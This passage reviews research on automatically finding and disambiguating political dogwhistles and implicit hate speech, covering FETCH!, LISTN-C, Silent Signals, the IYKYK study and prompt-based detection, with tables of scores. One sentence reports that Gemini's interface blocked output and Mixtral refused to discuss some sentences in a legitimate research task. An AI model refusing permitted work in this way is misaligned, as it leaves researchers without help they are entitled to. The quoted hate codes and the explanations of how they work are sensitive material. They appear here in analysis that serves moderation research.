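FETCH! (Finding Emergent Dog Whistles Through Common Habitats) tests these methods on three collections of posts. Sasse and colleagues took the known dogwhistles that occur in each collection, mostly from the 340-entry glossary, and gave the programs 20% of them as seeds for finding the other 80%. Both parts had the same mix of short and long phrases, and any surface form of a hidden term counted as correct.

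| | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | About 16,000 | About 300,000 | 7 million |
| Selection | GPT-4 had judged every post to contain a dogwhistle | Downloaded in sequence over a short period | 1 million tweets with a listed term, 6 million without |
| Hidden terms | 238 | 243 | 136 |

The numbers of hidden terms in the table are the ones that fit the published recall figures. For Gab, the paper reports only 77 dogwhistles in total, which would leave about 62 hidden, but none of its recall figures is possible with 62 hidden terms.

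The researchers wanted to spare human reviewers, so they scored the programs with F0.5, a version of the F-score that gives precision more weight than recall:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Each cell below gives precision, recall and F0.5, all in per cent, for the variant of each method with the highest F0.5.

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
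| Word2vec | 5.5 / 8.4 / 5.9 | 1.6 / 4.1 / 1.9 | 3.0 / 1.5 / 2.5 |
| Masked language model | 2.0 / 0.4 / 1.1 | 0.2 / 9.5 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Phrase detector | 1.9 / 3.4 / 2.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.7 / 0.6 |
| EarShot, keyword extractor | 14.9 / 13.4 / 14.6 | 14.8 / 1.6 / 5.7 | 10.0 / 1.5 / 4.6 |
| EarShot, direct | 20.3 / 56.3 / 23.3 | 3.0 / 13.6 / 3.5 | 0.9 / 60.3 / 1.2 |

EarShot scores highest on all three collections, but only its Reddit result is good enough to be useful. On Reddit, its direct version found 134 of the 238 hidden terms, and about one in five of its candidates was correct. The masked language model and the phrase detector did worse than word2vec on all three collections, although they are more elaborate.

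The winning scores on Gab and Twitter depend on a few terms. The percentages are consistent with four correct answers among 27 candidates on Gab and two among 20 on Twitter. Word2vec also found two terms on Twitter, but its list of candidates was longer. With numbers this small, one more lucky guess would change the scores a lot.

F0.5 also obscures a choice that matters to anyone compiling a glossary, between finding more terms and reviewing fewer candidates. On Twitter, the keyword version scores far higher than the direct version, although it found only two hidden terms and the direct version found 82. The direct version scores lower because its precision is only 0.94%, which means that a reviewer would have to read about 106 candidates for every true term, or about 8,700 to collect all 82. At one minute each, that would take 145 hours.

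A large platform could staff 18 shifts if it had to do the work only once, since identifying a new code helps with every later post that contains it. But one minute per candidate is optimistic, because the reviewer has to read several posts that use the term. Reviewers who don't know the codes could also go through all 8,700 candidates and discard many of the 82. The crowdworkers in Kruk and colleagues' test usually missed the coded meaning even when the dogwhistle was in front of them.

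### What the programs missed

None of the programs found the "OK" hand sign, the milk emoji or the emoji version of the SS logo. Sasse and colleagues blame the way language models break text into pieces, which often works badly for emoji.

The programs also missed phrases with common innocent uses, including "Federal Reserve", "Willie Horton" and "Barack Hussein Obama". The last is especially hard to detect because it always refers to the former president, and the signal is the speaker's choice to include his middle name.

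The programs also had difficulty with recent terms. They missed "save women's sports" and "jogger", a racist code that dates from the 2020 killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. They did better with older, more famous terms such as "George Soros" and "illegal aliens". This is a serious weakness in a method meant to find new codes, though EarShot did find a few newer terms on Reddit, including "genderist". The Twitter data run from 2017 to 2022, so a term from 2020 may also have had fewer examples.

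On Gab, word2vec returned subtle terms such as "Baltimore", which some speakers use like "inner city", while EarShot's best version mostly returned open slurs. On Twitter, word2vec tended to return variants of its seeds, but EarShot connected "mass migration" with "illegal aliens". Sasse and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which seems sensible, but they did not test the combination.

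### What counts as a correct answer

To build the Twitter collection, Sasse and colleagues searched about a billion tweets for listed terms using regular expressions (text-matching patterns). They kept a million matching tweets and six million others, so one tweet in seven contains a listed term. If the normal rate were one in a hundred, the terms would be about 14 times as common in the sample as on Twitter. This oversampling makes discovery easier than it would be on Twitter itself, although they call this their realistic setting.

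A match also doesn't prove that a term was used as code. The researchers defend the method by arguing that most dogwhistles are fairly distinctive, but their list for Twitter includes "Google", "butterfly", "steroids", "public school" and "working class". Returning "public school" counts as correct even if every tweet that contains the phrase is about schools. And if nobody in the sample used "butterfly" as code, a program that reasonably leaves it out still loses recall.

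The Gab collection has the same problem. One of the paper's example posts claims that medieval expulsions of Jews had practical reasons "that echo today's reasons". Sasse and colleagues treat "echo" as a dogwhistle because antisemites call triple parentheses "echoes". The post is plainly antisemitic, but it names Jews openly, and "echo" looks like an ordinary verb.

The scoring can also be too harsh, because a real code that is missing from the glossary counts as a mistake. The researchers therefore read the output of their best systems to look for terms that nobody had listed. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in the film *Black Panther*. One user had written "I hate Wakandans", apparently meaning Black people. On Reddit they found "zogbots", for people supposedly under the control of a "Zionist Occupied Government", and on Twitter they found no new terms.

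"Wakanda" is a convincing discovery. "Zogbots" is a variation on a listed term, which a good filter might catch from its first three letters. The case for "brainwashing" is weak. In one of the two quoted posts, the writer is complaining about schools, and in the other, the antisemitism comes from an open slur next to the word. The researchers do not report how many candidates they read to find these terms, so the precision is unknown.

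### Who uses the word

The methods in FETCH! ignore who wrote each post, so they miss evidence about the speaker's persona. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) introduces LISTN-C, which uses this evidence to look for words characteristic of a community, whether or not they resemble any seed term.

De Kock applied it to more than 4 million Reddit posts from the manosphere, a loose network of anti-women communities that includes incels, between April and December 2018. The method has four steps:

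1. For each month, it measures how much more often each user writes each word than Reddit users in general do. If someone uses a word 20 times per 10,000 words and the general rate is once, the ratio is 20. The method takes the logarithm, about 3.0, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It compresses this huge table of users and words into a vector of 100 numbers for each user and each word. Multiplying a user's vector by a word's vector approximately recovers the original entry. A penalty discourages large changes from one month to the next.
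3. It sorts the users into five groups with similar vectors and averages each group.
4. It scores each word by how strongly it is associated with any one group in any one month.

The test set had 1,803 words, 944 of which were manosphere language according to existing word lists or to de Kock and a specialist in the subject. The table shows average precision, which is high when a method ranks the manosphere words near the top.

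| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours of known terms, word2vec | 0.56 |
| Best method based only on word counts | 0.68 |
| LISTN-C, all users averaged together | 0.63 |
| LISTN-C, 5 groups | 0.77 |
| LISTN-C, 100 groups | 0.70 |

Starting from known terms was hardly better than chance. De Kock suggests that these terms may not have been varied enough, which would limit the programs in FETCH! too. Dividing the users into groups helped a lot, probably because groups such as pick-up artists and incels have different vocabularies. Surprisingly, adding information about which users posted in the same threads did not improve the result.

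It is less clear that information about time helps. The comparison doesn't include a version of LISTN-C without the monthly steps, and the simpler word-count methods did slightly worse when they used monthly data. However, De Kock found that established in-group words change less from month to month than other words of the same frequency, perhaps because members want to show that they use them correctly. A future method could use that stability to help find in-group words.

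We can learn little about dogwhistles from these results. De Kock tested mostly newly coined words, such as "foid", an incel insult for a woman, because dogwhistles are hard for researchers to identify. A coined word stands out against ordinary Reddit posts, but an ordinary word used as code, such as "Google", does not. LISTN-C gives each word one score, so, like word2vec, it has difficulty with words whose coded use is rare.

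In later work, de Kock and colleagues used LISTN-C to propose 3,050 words from an incel forum and 3,050 from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Experts confirmed 46% of the incel words but only 13% (399) of the Stormfront words. A reviewer would therefore read about two candidates per true term on the incel forum and eight on Stormfront, far fewer than 106. But this task is easier, because any characteristic word counts and everyone on the forum belongs to the community of interest.

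A language model could reduce the reading further. Llama 3.3 judged the same candidates and had an F-score of 0.80 for the incel words and 0.64 for the Stormfront words. Showing it example posts made it accept more words, both right and wrong. Its incel score was partly due to easy cases, since 570 of the confirmed words contain one of a few popular fragments such as "cel" or "maxx". Without those words, the score was 0.71.

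Communities have distinctive words for many reasons, most of them harmless. Sasse and colleagues warn that discovery software could expose codes that protect activists or marginalised people. It might also mistake the ordinary speech of a minority for a code.

### Words that change in one community

When an ordinary word becomes a dogwhistle, it should acquire its coded sense first among the people who use the code. Researchers in Sweden have looked for this change. In 2022, Niclas Hertzberg and colleagues studied how a Swedish language model represents dogwhistles. *Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change* (Boholm and Sayeed, 2023) compares the discussion forums Flashback, which is known for controversial opinions, including racist ones, and Familjeliv ("Family Life"), which is mainly about parenting.

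They tracked seven known Swedish terms about immigration. One was "återvandring" ("re-migration"), which suggests a voluntary return but can mean deportation. Another was "berika" ("enrich"), which some users apply sarcastically to crimes by immigrants. In 2004 a Familjeliv user wrote that a partner's origins were enriching. A year later, a Flashback user wrote that it might not be the first time "some enricher enriches a native".

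Boholm and Sayeed computed a vector for each term in each year and forum, then measured the angle between one year's vector and the next:

change = angle ÷ 180°

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16°, so the change would be 0.09. Some change appears even when a word's meaning is stable, because each year's posts are a different sample. To allow for this, the researchers mixed the posts from both years, split them at random and measured the difference, ten times over. They then calculated how far the real change exceeded these random ones:

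corrected change = (real change − average random change) ÷ (standard deviation of the random changes × √1.1)

If the real change is 0.09 and the random ones average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the corrected change is about 3.8, which would be strong evidence of a real shift.

The amounts of change differed significantly between the two forums under all five combinations of method and measure. Boholm and Sayeed conclude that a word that changes in one community but not in another may be an emerging dogwhistle. They add that such a difference is not sufficient evidence. It is quite weak evidence, for several reasons. They did not compare the seven terms with ordinary words, which may diverge between the forums just as much. The measurements do not show whether a word's meaning shifted towards its coded sense or towards some new topic. The methods often disagreed about which changes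 were large. Some of the terms were also very rare on Familjeliv, where "globalist" occurred 122 times, compared with 31,156 on Flashback.

The order in which communities adopt a term may be more useful. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Who leads?*, found that dogwhistle use on Flashback preceded use on Familjeliv, but not the reverse. If that holds elsewhere, mainstream platforms could get early warning of new codes by watching more radical forums.

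*When Words Divide* (2026) applies a similar comparison to English. It uses social media posts from 2008 to 2023 to find the words that left-wing and right-wing communities use in the most different contexts. A reader can then inspect each word's closest neighbours on either side. This could produce candidate dogwhistles without any seed terms, but many of them would have no hidden meaning, because people on the left and right also use many words differently in open argument.

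### Newer models

FETCH! appears to have no published scores for systems from 2025 or 2026. EarShot used small language models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so a current model would very probably produce fewer false candidates. In the closest recent tests, a model judges whether a post contains coded language, which is similar to EarShot's last step.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) reports such a test on Chinese customer reviews, where the code disguises complaints and has little to do with hostility. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F-score. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms, while a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, had the highest precision. A team that wants to limit how many flagged reviews people must check might therefore choose a different model from a team that wants to miss as few coded reviews as possible.

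The prompt also affects the results. Firoozfar and colleagues compared prompts that included their own classification of the ways people disguise meaning, one of four older classifications, or no classification. Theirs gave the best results with all three language models they tried, both for recognising coded posts and for locating the coded words. EarShot's prompt only defines dogwhistles, so adding a description of how people form codes would be an easy improvement to try.

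Newer models may have trained on the glossary, so a higher score on FETCH! would be weak evidence that they can find unlisted terms. A more convincing test would have people who know the community check every candidate and report how many they rejected for each new term they confirmed.

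## Deciding whether a word is used in its coded sense

A search for "bankers" finds every post that contains the word, and most of those posts are about actual bankers. Disambiguation means deciding whether a particular use of a word is coded or literal.

Software has long had to make similar choices about ordinary words, such as whether "bank" means the side of a river or a business that lends money. Language models are now very good at this. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on English words in context, giving each model the dictionary's list of senses to choose from. The best model chose correctly 95.6% of the time. Before scoring, three professional lexicographers reviewed the suspicious answers in the key, changed 211 of them and removed 56 questions that had no right answer. The lexicographers agreed only moderately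 on the hardest questions (a kappa of 0.54).

Dogwhistles are harder to disambiguate than ordinary words with several senses, such as "bank". Dictionaries rarely list the coded sense, so the model needs another source for it. Writers who want deniability also choose sentences that make sense either way, while someone writing about a river bank has no reason to hide which sense they mean. Researchers have tried to address these problems by giving the model a definition of the coded sense, posts that use the word, or a general explanation of how people hide meaning.

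### A definition and ten sentences

Kruk and colleagues supplied a definition. They had found that models often failed to spot and explain dogwhistles unaided, although they did better than crowdworkers, so they gave the models an easier question:

1. Choose a term from the glossary and collect ten sentences that contain it.
2. Give the model a general definition of dogwhistles, the term, and the term's coded sense.
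3. Ask which of the ten sentences use the term as a dogwhistle, with a label and a reason for each.
4. Ask the same question again in a new conversation, and keep only the labels that come out the same every time.

The researchers hoped a model would judge better if it could compare several uses of the same word. They tested this on 124 sentences they had labelled by hand, some using a term in its coded sense and others using it innocently. The sentences covered 13 terms, most of which appeared in nine or ten sentences. Each model answered one, three or five times.

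GPT-4 did best, with precision of up to 96.2%, but its recall fell as the researchers required more agreement. In a test this small, 96% precision means at most five wrong flags, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

An example with invented numbers shows why repetition helps. Suppose a model reads 100 coded sentences and 400 innocent ones. Each time, it recognises 90% of the coded sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent ones.

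| | Coded sentences flagged | Innocent sentences flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| Three matching answers, if all errors are random | 73 | 0 or 1 | 99% |
| Three matching answers, if half the false alarms recur every time | 73 | 20 | 78% |

Random mistakes almost disappear, because the model is unlikely to make the same one three times. Recall also drops, from 90% to 73%, because the filter removes correct answers that the model doesn't repeat all three times. But if the model makes the same mistake consistently, such as treating any angry sentence about terrorists as being about Muslims, the filter will keep it.

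Kruk and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more stable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Precision fell by up to ten points. They don't explain why, but the mistakes may have also become more consistent, so the filter removed fewer of them.

Prompting the models to give reasons improved their performance by 5 to 10 points, while asking OpenAI's GPT models for a list or a strict data format lowered theirs by 3 to 5. Gemini and Mixtral performed poorly when given ten sentences at once, and sometimes gave no answer. Google's interface blocked some of Gemini's output on sentences with words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even with the adjustable safety settings turned off, and Mixtral refused to discuss some sentences containing "fatherless".

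### The Silent Signals dataset

The researchers then had GPT-4 judge 100,000 texts sampled from their keyword matches three times each. It consistently labelled 16,550 of them as coded. These became Silent Signals, a collection of 13,220 Reddit comments and 3,330 excerpts from speeches in Congress, dated between 1900 and 2023. They contain 298 of the 340 dogwhistles in the glossary.

Precision was lower in the hand check of 400 texts described earlier than in the small test. It was 85.3%, or 89.4% counting coded senses that the glossary does not list.

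A lower base rate of coded uses could account for this whole drop, even if GPT-4 performed just as well. In the small test, the precision that Kruk and colleagues quote for comparison is 95.7%, or about 22 right flags for every wrong one. The real shares of coded uses are unknown, but suppose they were half of the test sentences and only a fifth of the 100,000 matches. There would then be four times as many innocent uses per coded use as in the test, so the ratio of right to wrong flags would fall from 22 to about 5.6, and precision would be about 85%.

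The prompt's wording may have added some errors. Asking which of ten sentences are coded implies that at least one is. This was true of every set in the small test but would often be false for ten random uses of a common word.

It is tempting to read 16,550 out of 100,000 as a finding that people use these words as code 16.55% of the time. It is not one, because the figure depends on how the researchers chose the texts and on which errors GPT-4 made:

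- Every text already contained a listed term, so the figure cannot describe posts in general.
- The Reddit comments came from 45 forums that the researchers chose as controversial, including r/Coontown and r/The_Donald. Coded uses are probably more common there than on the rest of Reddit.
- The researchers had removed four very common terms from the congressional search, as the account of their glossary search explained. They also took fewer Reddit comments containing "based" and "single", which are usually innocent. Both steps raise the coded share.
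- GPT-4 missed some coded uses, and others failed the test of three matching answers.

The effect of the last point depends on recall:

share really coded = share kept × precision ÷ recall

Given the 85.3% precision from the hand check, the coded share of the 100,000 texts would be about 16% at 90% recall, 20% at 70%, and 28% at 50%. Nobody labelled the 83,450 texts that GPT-4 did not keep, so the actual recall is unknown.

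The collection is more useful for studying how coded uses change over time, since it excludes most of the literal ones. Kruk and colleagues found that racist dogwhistles in Congress became more common from the start of the civil rights movement and peaked in years of major debates about welfare and tax, including the welfare reform of 1996. Anti-vaccine dogwhistles on Reddit peaked in 2021, after the Covid-19 vaccines became available. These patterns are plausible, but a year with more debate about welfare will contain more welfare-related words in every sense. Dividing the coded uses by all uses of the same words in each year would show whether politicians spoke in code more often or only discussed the subject more.

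### Describing the innocent sense as well

Kruk and colleagues told the models a word's coded sense but not its ordinary one. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) describes both. Its vocabularies of offensive terms, drawn from the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary, contain 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. Each entry explains all of a term's meanings and when the term is offensive. One Greek word, for example, means "sister" or "nun" but is also an insult for gay men.

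When a post contains a listed term, a language model reads the post with the term's description, decides whether this use is offensive, and writes an explanation for the user. The researchers instructed the model to be lenient when members of a group use an insult about themselves, and to treat quotations as harmless, which should keep much counter-speech from being marked offensive.

A separate prompt asks whether the post attacks a group in any other way, and the system flags the post if either answer is yes. Unlike requiring three matching answers, this increases false positives. If each check wrongly flagged 5% of harmless posts and the errors were independent, the system would wrongly flag almost 10%. But it can also catch attacks that contain no listed word. Liartis and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 tweets in the three languages, and it did better in human evaluation than a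 language model without the vocabulary.

The researchers removed words that are not derogatory in themselves, so the vocabularies consist mainly of insults and would exclude "inner city". But the same design would work with a glossary of dogwhistles. Describing the literal sense might also prevent some of GPT-4's errors with words like "terrorist".

### Learning a word from the posts that use it

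Definitions don't help with terms that nobody has defined. In *IYKYK*, de Kock and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise and define a community's words from posts. They collected 19.4 million posts from the incel forum and Stormfront, and took 3,050 candidate words for each community from LISTN-C.

For each forum, a single sociologist who specialises in such groups read ten posts per word and decided whether the word was in-group language. To check that the task was clear, one of the researchers also labelled 50 words from each forum, and agreed well with the experts (kappas of 0.76 and 0.79). The experts were told to accept borderline words, so the final list is deliberately broad.

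The researchers then gave seven language models four versions of the prompt. The shortest contained only the word and a definition of in-group language. The next added the experts' instructions, including the name of the forum and its ideology. The other two also included either one or ten posts containing the word.

Llama 3.3 was best at picking out in-group words, with F-scores of 80.0 out of 100 for the incel forum and 64.4 for Stormfront. The Stormfront task was harder because the experts had accepted a far smaller share of the candidates. A program that accepted every word would score 63 on the incel list and only 23 on the Stormfront list, so Llama improved on that baseline more for Stormfront.

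The experts' instructions raised these scores by about ten points, but adding posts did not reliably raise them further. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the posts may have made the models accept too many words by linking each word to an extremist forum.

Posts helped far more when the task was to define a word. Experts judged 2,400 of Llama's definitions, 300 for each combination of forum and prompt version. With instructions and ten posts, 90.3% of the incel definitions were correct, about twice the share with the shortest prompt. The same prompt got 73.5% correct for Stormfront, where adding one post improved the definitions a lot but adding nine more helped little.

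The kind of word probably explains the difference. When an incel writes about exercising to "looksmaxx", the meaning is easy to guess because the word contains "looks" and the sentence is about improving them. Stormfront's acronyms give fewer clues. One post, by someone searching for a branch of the Ku Klux Klan to join, ended with "KLASP". Llama expanded this as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", but it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". A reader can tell from the post that the letters are some kind of Klan sign-off, but can't learn what they stand for from similar posts unless one of them spells it out.

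A moderator who relied on Llama's translation of coded language could miss references to suicide and mass murder. In one post that used incel terms for both, Llama interpreted the term for suicide as forming romantic relationships and the term for mass murder as extreme distress or rage.

### When the examples are all literal

Example posts can also mislead a model about ordinary words, as with "apache", whose ten posts were all about helicopters. The researchers think more posts might help, but the number needed could be large. If a share *p* of a word's uses are coded, the chance that ten random posts contain no coded use is:

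(1 − *p*)^10

This chance is about 11% when 20% of uses are coded and about 74% when 3% are, as in the earlier keyword example. At 3%, a researcher would need 99 posts to have a 95% chance of including at least one coded use. If only one were coded, the model would have to detect it among 98 literal uses.

Picking only the coded posts would solve this, but Kruk and colleagues' method for identifying them requires a definition, which itself has to come from coded posts. A person who knows the code can solve this by supplying one good example. Otherwise, the best source of examples is probably a forum where the coded use is common.

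*IYKYK* also included a task that resembles disambiguation, in which the models listed all the in-group words in a post. But the researchers checked these answers against the experts' verdict on the word in general. If "apache" were the word being tested and the post was about a helicopter, a model that correctly left it out would lose a mark. The scores therefore do not measure whether a model can tell a coded use from a literal one.

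### Further training on forum text

De Kock and colleagues trained a model on posts instead of putting them in the prompt. They started with XLM-T, a small model already trained on social media text, and trained it to predict hidden words in about nine million posts from each forum, which needs no labels. They then trained it to grade posts from a separate collection for how radical they were and how urgently they called for intervention.

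The table shows the average F-score across the grades in English, out of 100.

| Extra training text | Urgency of intervention | Level of radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 |
| Incel forum | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 |

Extra training on forum posts usually helped, even though the graded posts came mainly from jihadists and the far right, not from incels. But training on Stormfront posts slightly reduced the score for urgency, and results on French posts were mixed, probably because nearly all the forum text was in English.

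The same researchers also tested the models on ordinary hate speech. Training on Stormfront raised the score for detecting hatred of immigrants from 77.0 to 78.1, while training on the incel forum raised the score for detecting misogyny from 78.8 to 79.9. Neither forum improved the score for the other kind of hatred. So the training text should come from a community hostile to the group in question, and even then the improvement is about one point. None of these tests involved deciding whether a particular word was coded, so it is unclear how much this training would help with "apache".

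### Telling the model how people hide meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues wrote a prompt that described 11 general methods of hiding meaning but gave no information about individual terms. They developed the list of methods from earlier research and samples of posts, and tested the prompt on the 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts described in the section on labelling. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 recognised posts that used each method, with and without the list in its prompt. Some posts used several methods.

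| How the meaning is hidden | Published example | Posts | Found without list | Found with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered letters | "w33d" for "weed" | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Similar sound | "not see" for "Nazi" | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Shortening | "DV" for "domestic violence" | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| A cipher or other fixed rule | "1312" for "ACAB", a slogan against the police | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |
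| A new meaning for an existing word or sign | "accountant" for "sex worker" | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| A newly built word | "covidiot" | 56 | 51.8% | 82.1% |
| A nickname for a person or company | "the bald billionaire" for Jeff Bezos | 29 | 62.1% | 100% |
| Euphemism or vague description | "passed away" for "died" | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Metaphor or association | "snow" for "cocaine" | 45 | 73.3% | 93.3% |
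| Emoji and pictures | A juice carton for "Jews" | 72 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Another language or script | "muerte" for "death" | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Among the methods with more than 50 posts, ciphers and fixed rules gained the most from the list. "1312" replaces each letter of "ACAB" with its position in the alphabet, as "88" does with the two Hs of "Heil Hitler". A model that has learned this rule can decode new numbers.

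Giving an existing word a new meaning is the method closest to a typical dogwhistle. With the list, GPT-5.4 recognised only 71.1% of the posts that did this, the lowest share for any method. This makes sense, because no rule connects "accountant" to its coded meaning, and a model that has learned that ordinary words sometimes acquire secret meanings may not have learned that "accountant" has one.

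Firoozfar and colleagues warn that these figures may make their list look better than it is, because they also used it to sort the posts into rows. The overall results avoid this problem, because the annotators decided whether each post was coded before considering how it was coded. The next table shows accuracy and recall, in per cent, without and with the list. The Chinese results come from 800 of the Google Maps reviews collected for *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. Some customers disguised complaints in these reviews by using words that sound like other words.

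| Model | English: accuracy | English: coded posts found | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: coded reviews found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 → 84.3 | 60.3 → 77.2 | 58.3 → 70.0 | 17.1 → 41.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 → 83.2 | 71.9 → 80.2 | 71.9 → 80.7 | 53.6 → 78.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8 → 82.8 | 66.9 → 73.4 | 54.9 → 62.9 | 11.5 → 25.5 |

In English, GPT-5.4 gained almost six points of accuracy, mainly because it missed fewer coded posts. Its precision fell from 87.9% to 86.3%. Sonnet 4.6 gained only one point, because it flagged more innocent posts as well as more coded ones. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's gain came from the 600 Bluesky posts, where its accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.0%. Its accuracy on TikTok rose by less than three points.

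Two of the four older lists that the researchers tried made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with no list, perhaps because a model given certain tricks to look for is more likely to miss others. Removing any one of the 11 methods from the new list lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.9 points.

The models did worse in Chinese, although they gained more from the list. About half of the 800 reviews were coded, so labeling every review innocent would be 51% accurate. DeepSeek V4 barely beat that without the list, and even with the list it missed three quarters of the coded reviews. The researchers had not adapted the list to Chinese.

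The Chinese scores may also have been lowered because the researchers told the models to count an expression only if its hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. Some of the codes in the reviews are only playful, such as writing "fried chicken" for a similar-sounding word that means "super". A model that followed the instruction would leave these out, which would reduce its recall.

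### Coded does not mean hostile

The scores in this study do not measure how well the method detects hatred. A correctly flagged post might be about drugs, sex work or a death in the family, and its author might be a vulnerable person trying to keep a platform from hiding the post. Firoozfar and colleagues say that their method cannot reveal a writer's purpose, and that separate models or people should judge the target, context and harm.

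Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, used a similar list to look for hostility specifically. In their prompt, they described six devices that occur in hateful posts (irony, metaphor, puns, idioms, abbreviations and argot, the private language of a group) and asked whether a sentence was implicit hate speech or neutral. The descriptions improved detection in Chinese and English. However, three people who sorted 200 posts by device agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.43), so a model's answer about which device a post uses may be less reliable than its answer about whether the post is hateful.

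Even for finding codes of every kind, test results are a poor guide to performance on a real site, because coded reviews are much rarer there. The collectors of the Chinese reviews found codes in only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read (0.35%), but 49% of the 800 reviews in the test were coded. The next table takes the models' error rates from that test when the prompt included the list, and applies them to 100,000 reviews of which 350 are coded.

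| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coded reviews found | 146 | 275 |
| Innocent reviews flagged | about 2,700 | about 17,100 |
| Precision in the test | 93.7% | 81.5% |
| Precision at 0.35% coded | about 5% | about 1.6% |

Sonnet was clearly better in the test but would take much more work to use here, since people would have to read about 17,400 reviews to find 275. A keyword search can reduce that work by selecting which posts to ask the model about, as it did for Silent Signals, but the system will then miss every code not on the keyword list.

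### Which context helps with which code

The three main studies addressed different questions using different texts, so their scores cannot show which approach is best. They are more useful for showing what a model needs to recognize a particular kind of coded language.

| | Definition (Kruk) | Example posts (de Kock) | General methods (Firoozfar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Whether this use of a listed term is coded | Whether a word belongs to a group's language, and what it means | Whether a post contains any coded expression |
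| What someone must know first | The term and its coded sense | The term and a forum that uses it | Nothing about the term |
| Codes it suits | Ordinary words with a known second sense | New words whose meaning shows in context | Respellings, soundalikes and number codes |
| Main weakness | Senses that the glossary lacks | Acronyms, and words whose examples are literal | Ordinary words with an arbitrary second sense |

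A definition is probably the only one of the three that would help with "Suédois", the French code that GPT-4o-mini took literally in *ToxiFrench*. Knowing that people sometimes reuse ordinary words would not be enough for a reader to connect Sweden with North Africa. A model needs less help with the juice carton, because it can find the connection from the similar sounds of "juice" and "Jews".

A system could combine all three by using the list of methods to find odd expressions, gathering posts to draft a definition, having a person check it, and then applying the definition to each new use. Nobody appears to have tested this combination. The system could also reserve the repeated questions for doubtful cases, since asking three times about every post triples the computation.

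All three studies leave out who is speaking, which Henderson and McCready consider the most important evidence. Silent Signals records the forum for each Reddit comment and the speaker and party for each speech, but GPT-4 saw only the text. Knowing the forum could change the answer a great deal. Suppose the wording of a post about "bankers" is three times as likely if the writer means Jews as if the writer means bankers. The chance that the word is coded is then about 8.5% on a site where 3% of uses are coded, and 75% on a forum where half are.

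Adding the forum or the author's history to the prompt would therefore probably make the answers more accurate on average. But it would also make mistakes more likely for people on a hostile forum who are complaining about mortgage rates or arguing with the other members. For them, the evidence in the post has to outweigh the evidence from the forum, so a reviewer should be able to see how much each contributed to a flag.

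## Detecting hostility that contains no code word

Many hostile posts contain no expression that a glossary could list. In "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white", every word has its ordinary meaning, but the sentence implies an insult to everyone else. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) examined 100 implicitly hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. Only 15 contained a coded symbol. The rest depended on devices such as irony (15), metaphor (7), idiom (17) or an approving or hostile description of someone (25), and some combined several of these.

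Understanding most of these tweets takes general knowledge rather than inside knowledge. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", which is praise or mockery depending on the outfit and the speaker. Another example, "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", is friendly when said to a holidaymaker but cruel when said to a member of a group whose persecutors put people in camps.

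### The unstated premise

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, quote a mild example that their detector missed: "Women already have the right to vote, so why are you fighting for it?" A reader gets from these words to an insult in several steps:

1. The writer says that women can vote, which is true in nearly every country.
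2. The writer asks why someone is still fighting for the vote.
3. Feminists in those countries are campaigning about other things, so the reader looks for another point to the question.
4. The reader supplies a premise: once women could vote, they had nothing left to complain about.
5. It follows that women who still campaign for equality have no real grievance.

The hostility is in the fourth step, which is not in the text. That step also depends on the group, since replacing "women" with "men" makes the sentence merely puzzling.

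Whether the post is hateful is debatable. Gajewska and colleagues think it trivialises the struggle for equality, but many people would call it a dismissive political opinion, and a student might ask the question sincerely. A detector's score on posts like this partly measures how well its output matches the judgements of the people who labelled them.

In the test by Su and colleagues described earlier, a small model recognised much more of the disguised hostility when the prompt included the missing premise. Supplying that premise is difficult when nobody has written it down.

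### Latent Hatred

Early hate speech datasets contained mostly open abuse, because researchers had searched for slurs to find their examples. ElSherief and colleagues built Latent Hatred to fill the gap:

1. They took eight types of US hate group from a list by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors extremism. They collected 4.7 million tweets from the most-followed accounts of each type, dated 2015 to 2017.
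2. They kept tweets that contained words typical of each ideology. They then discarded any with a listed slur or swear word, and any that an older classifier judged offensive.
3. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 45.6% of the tweets.
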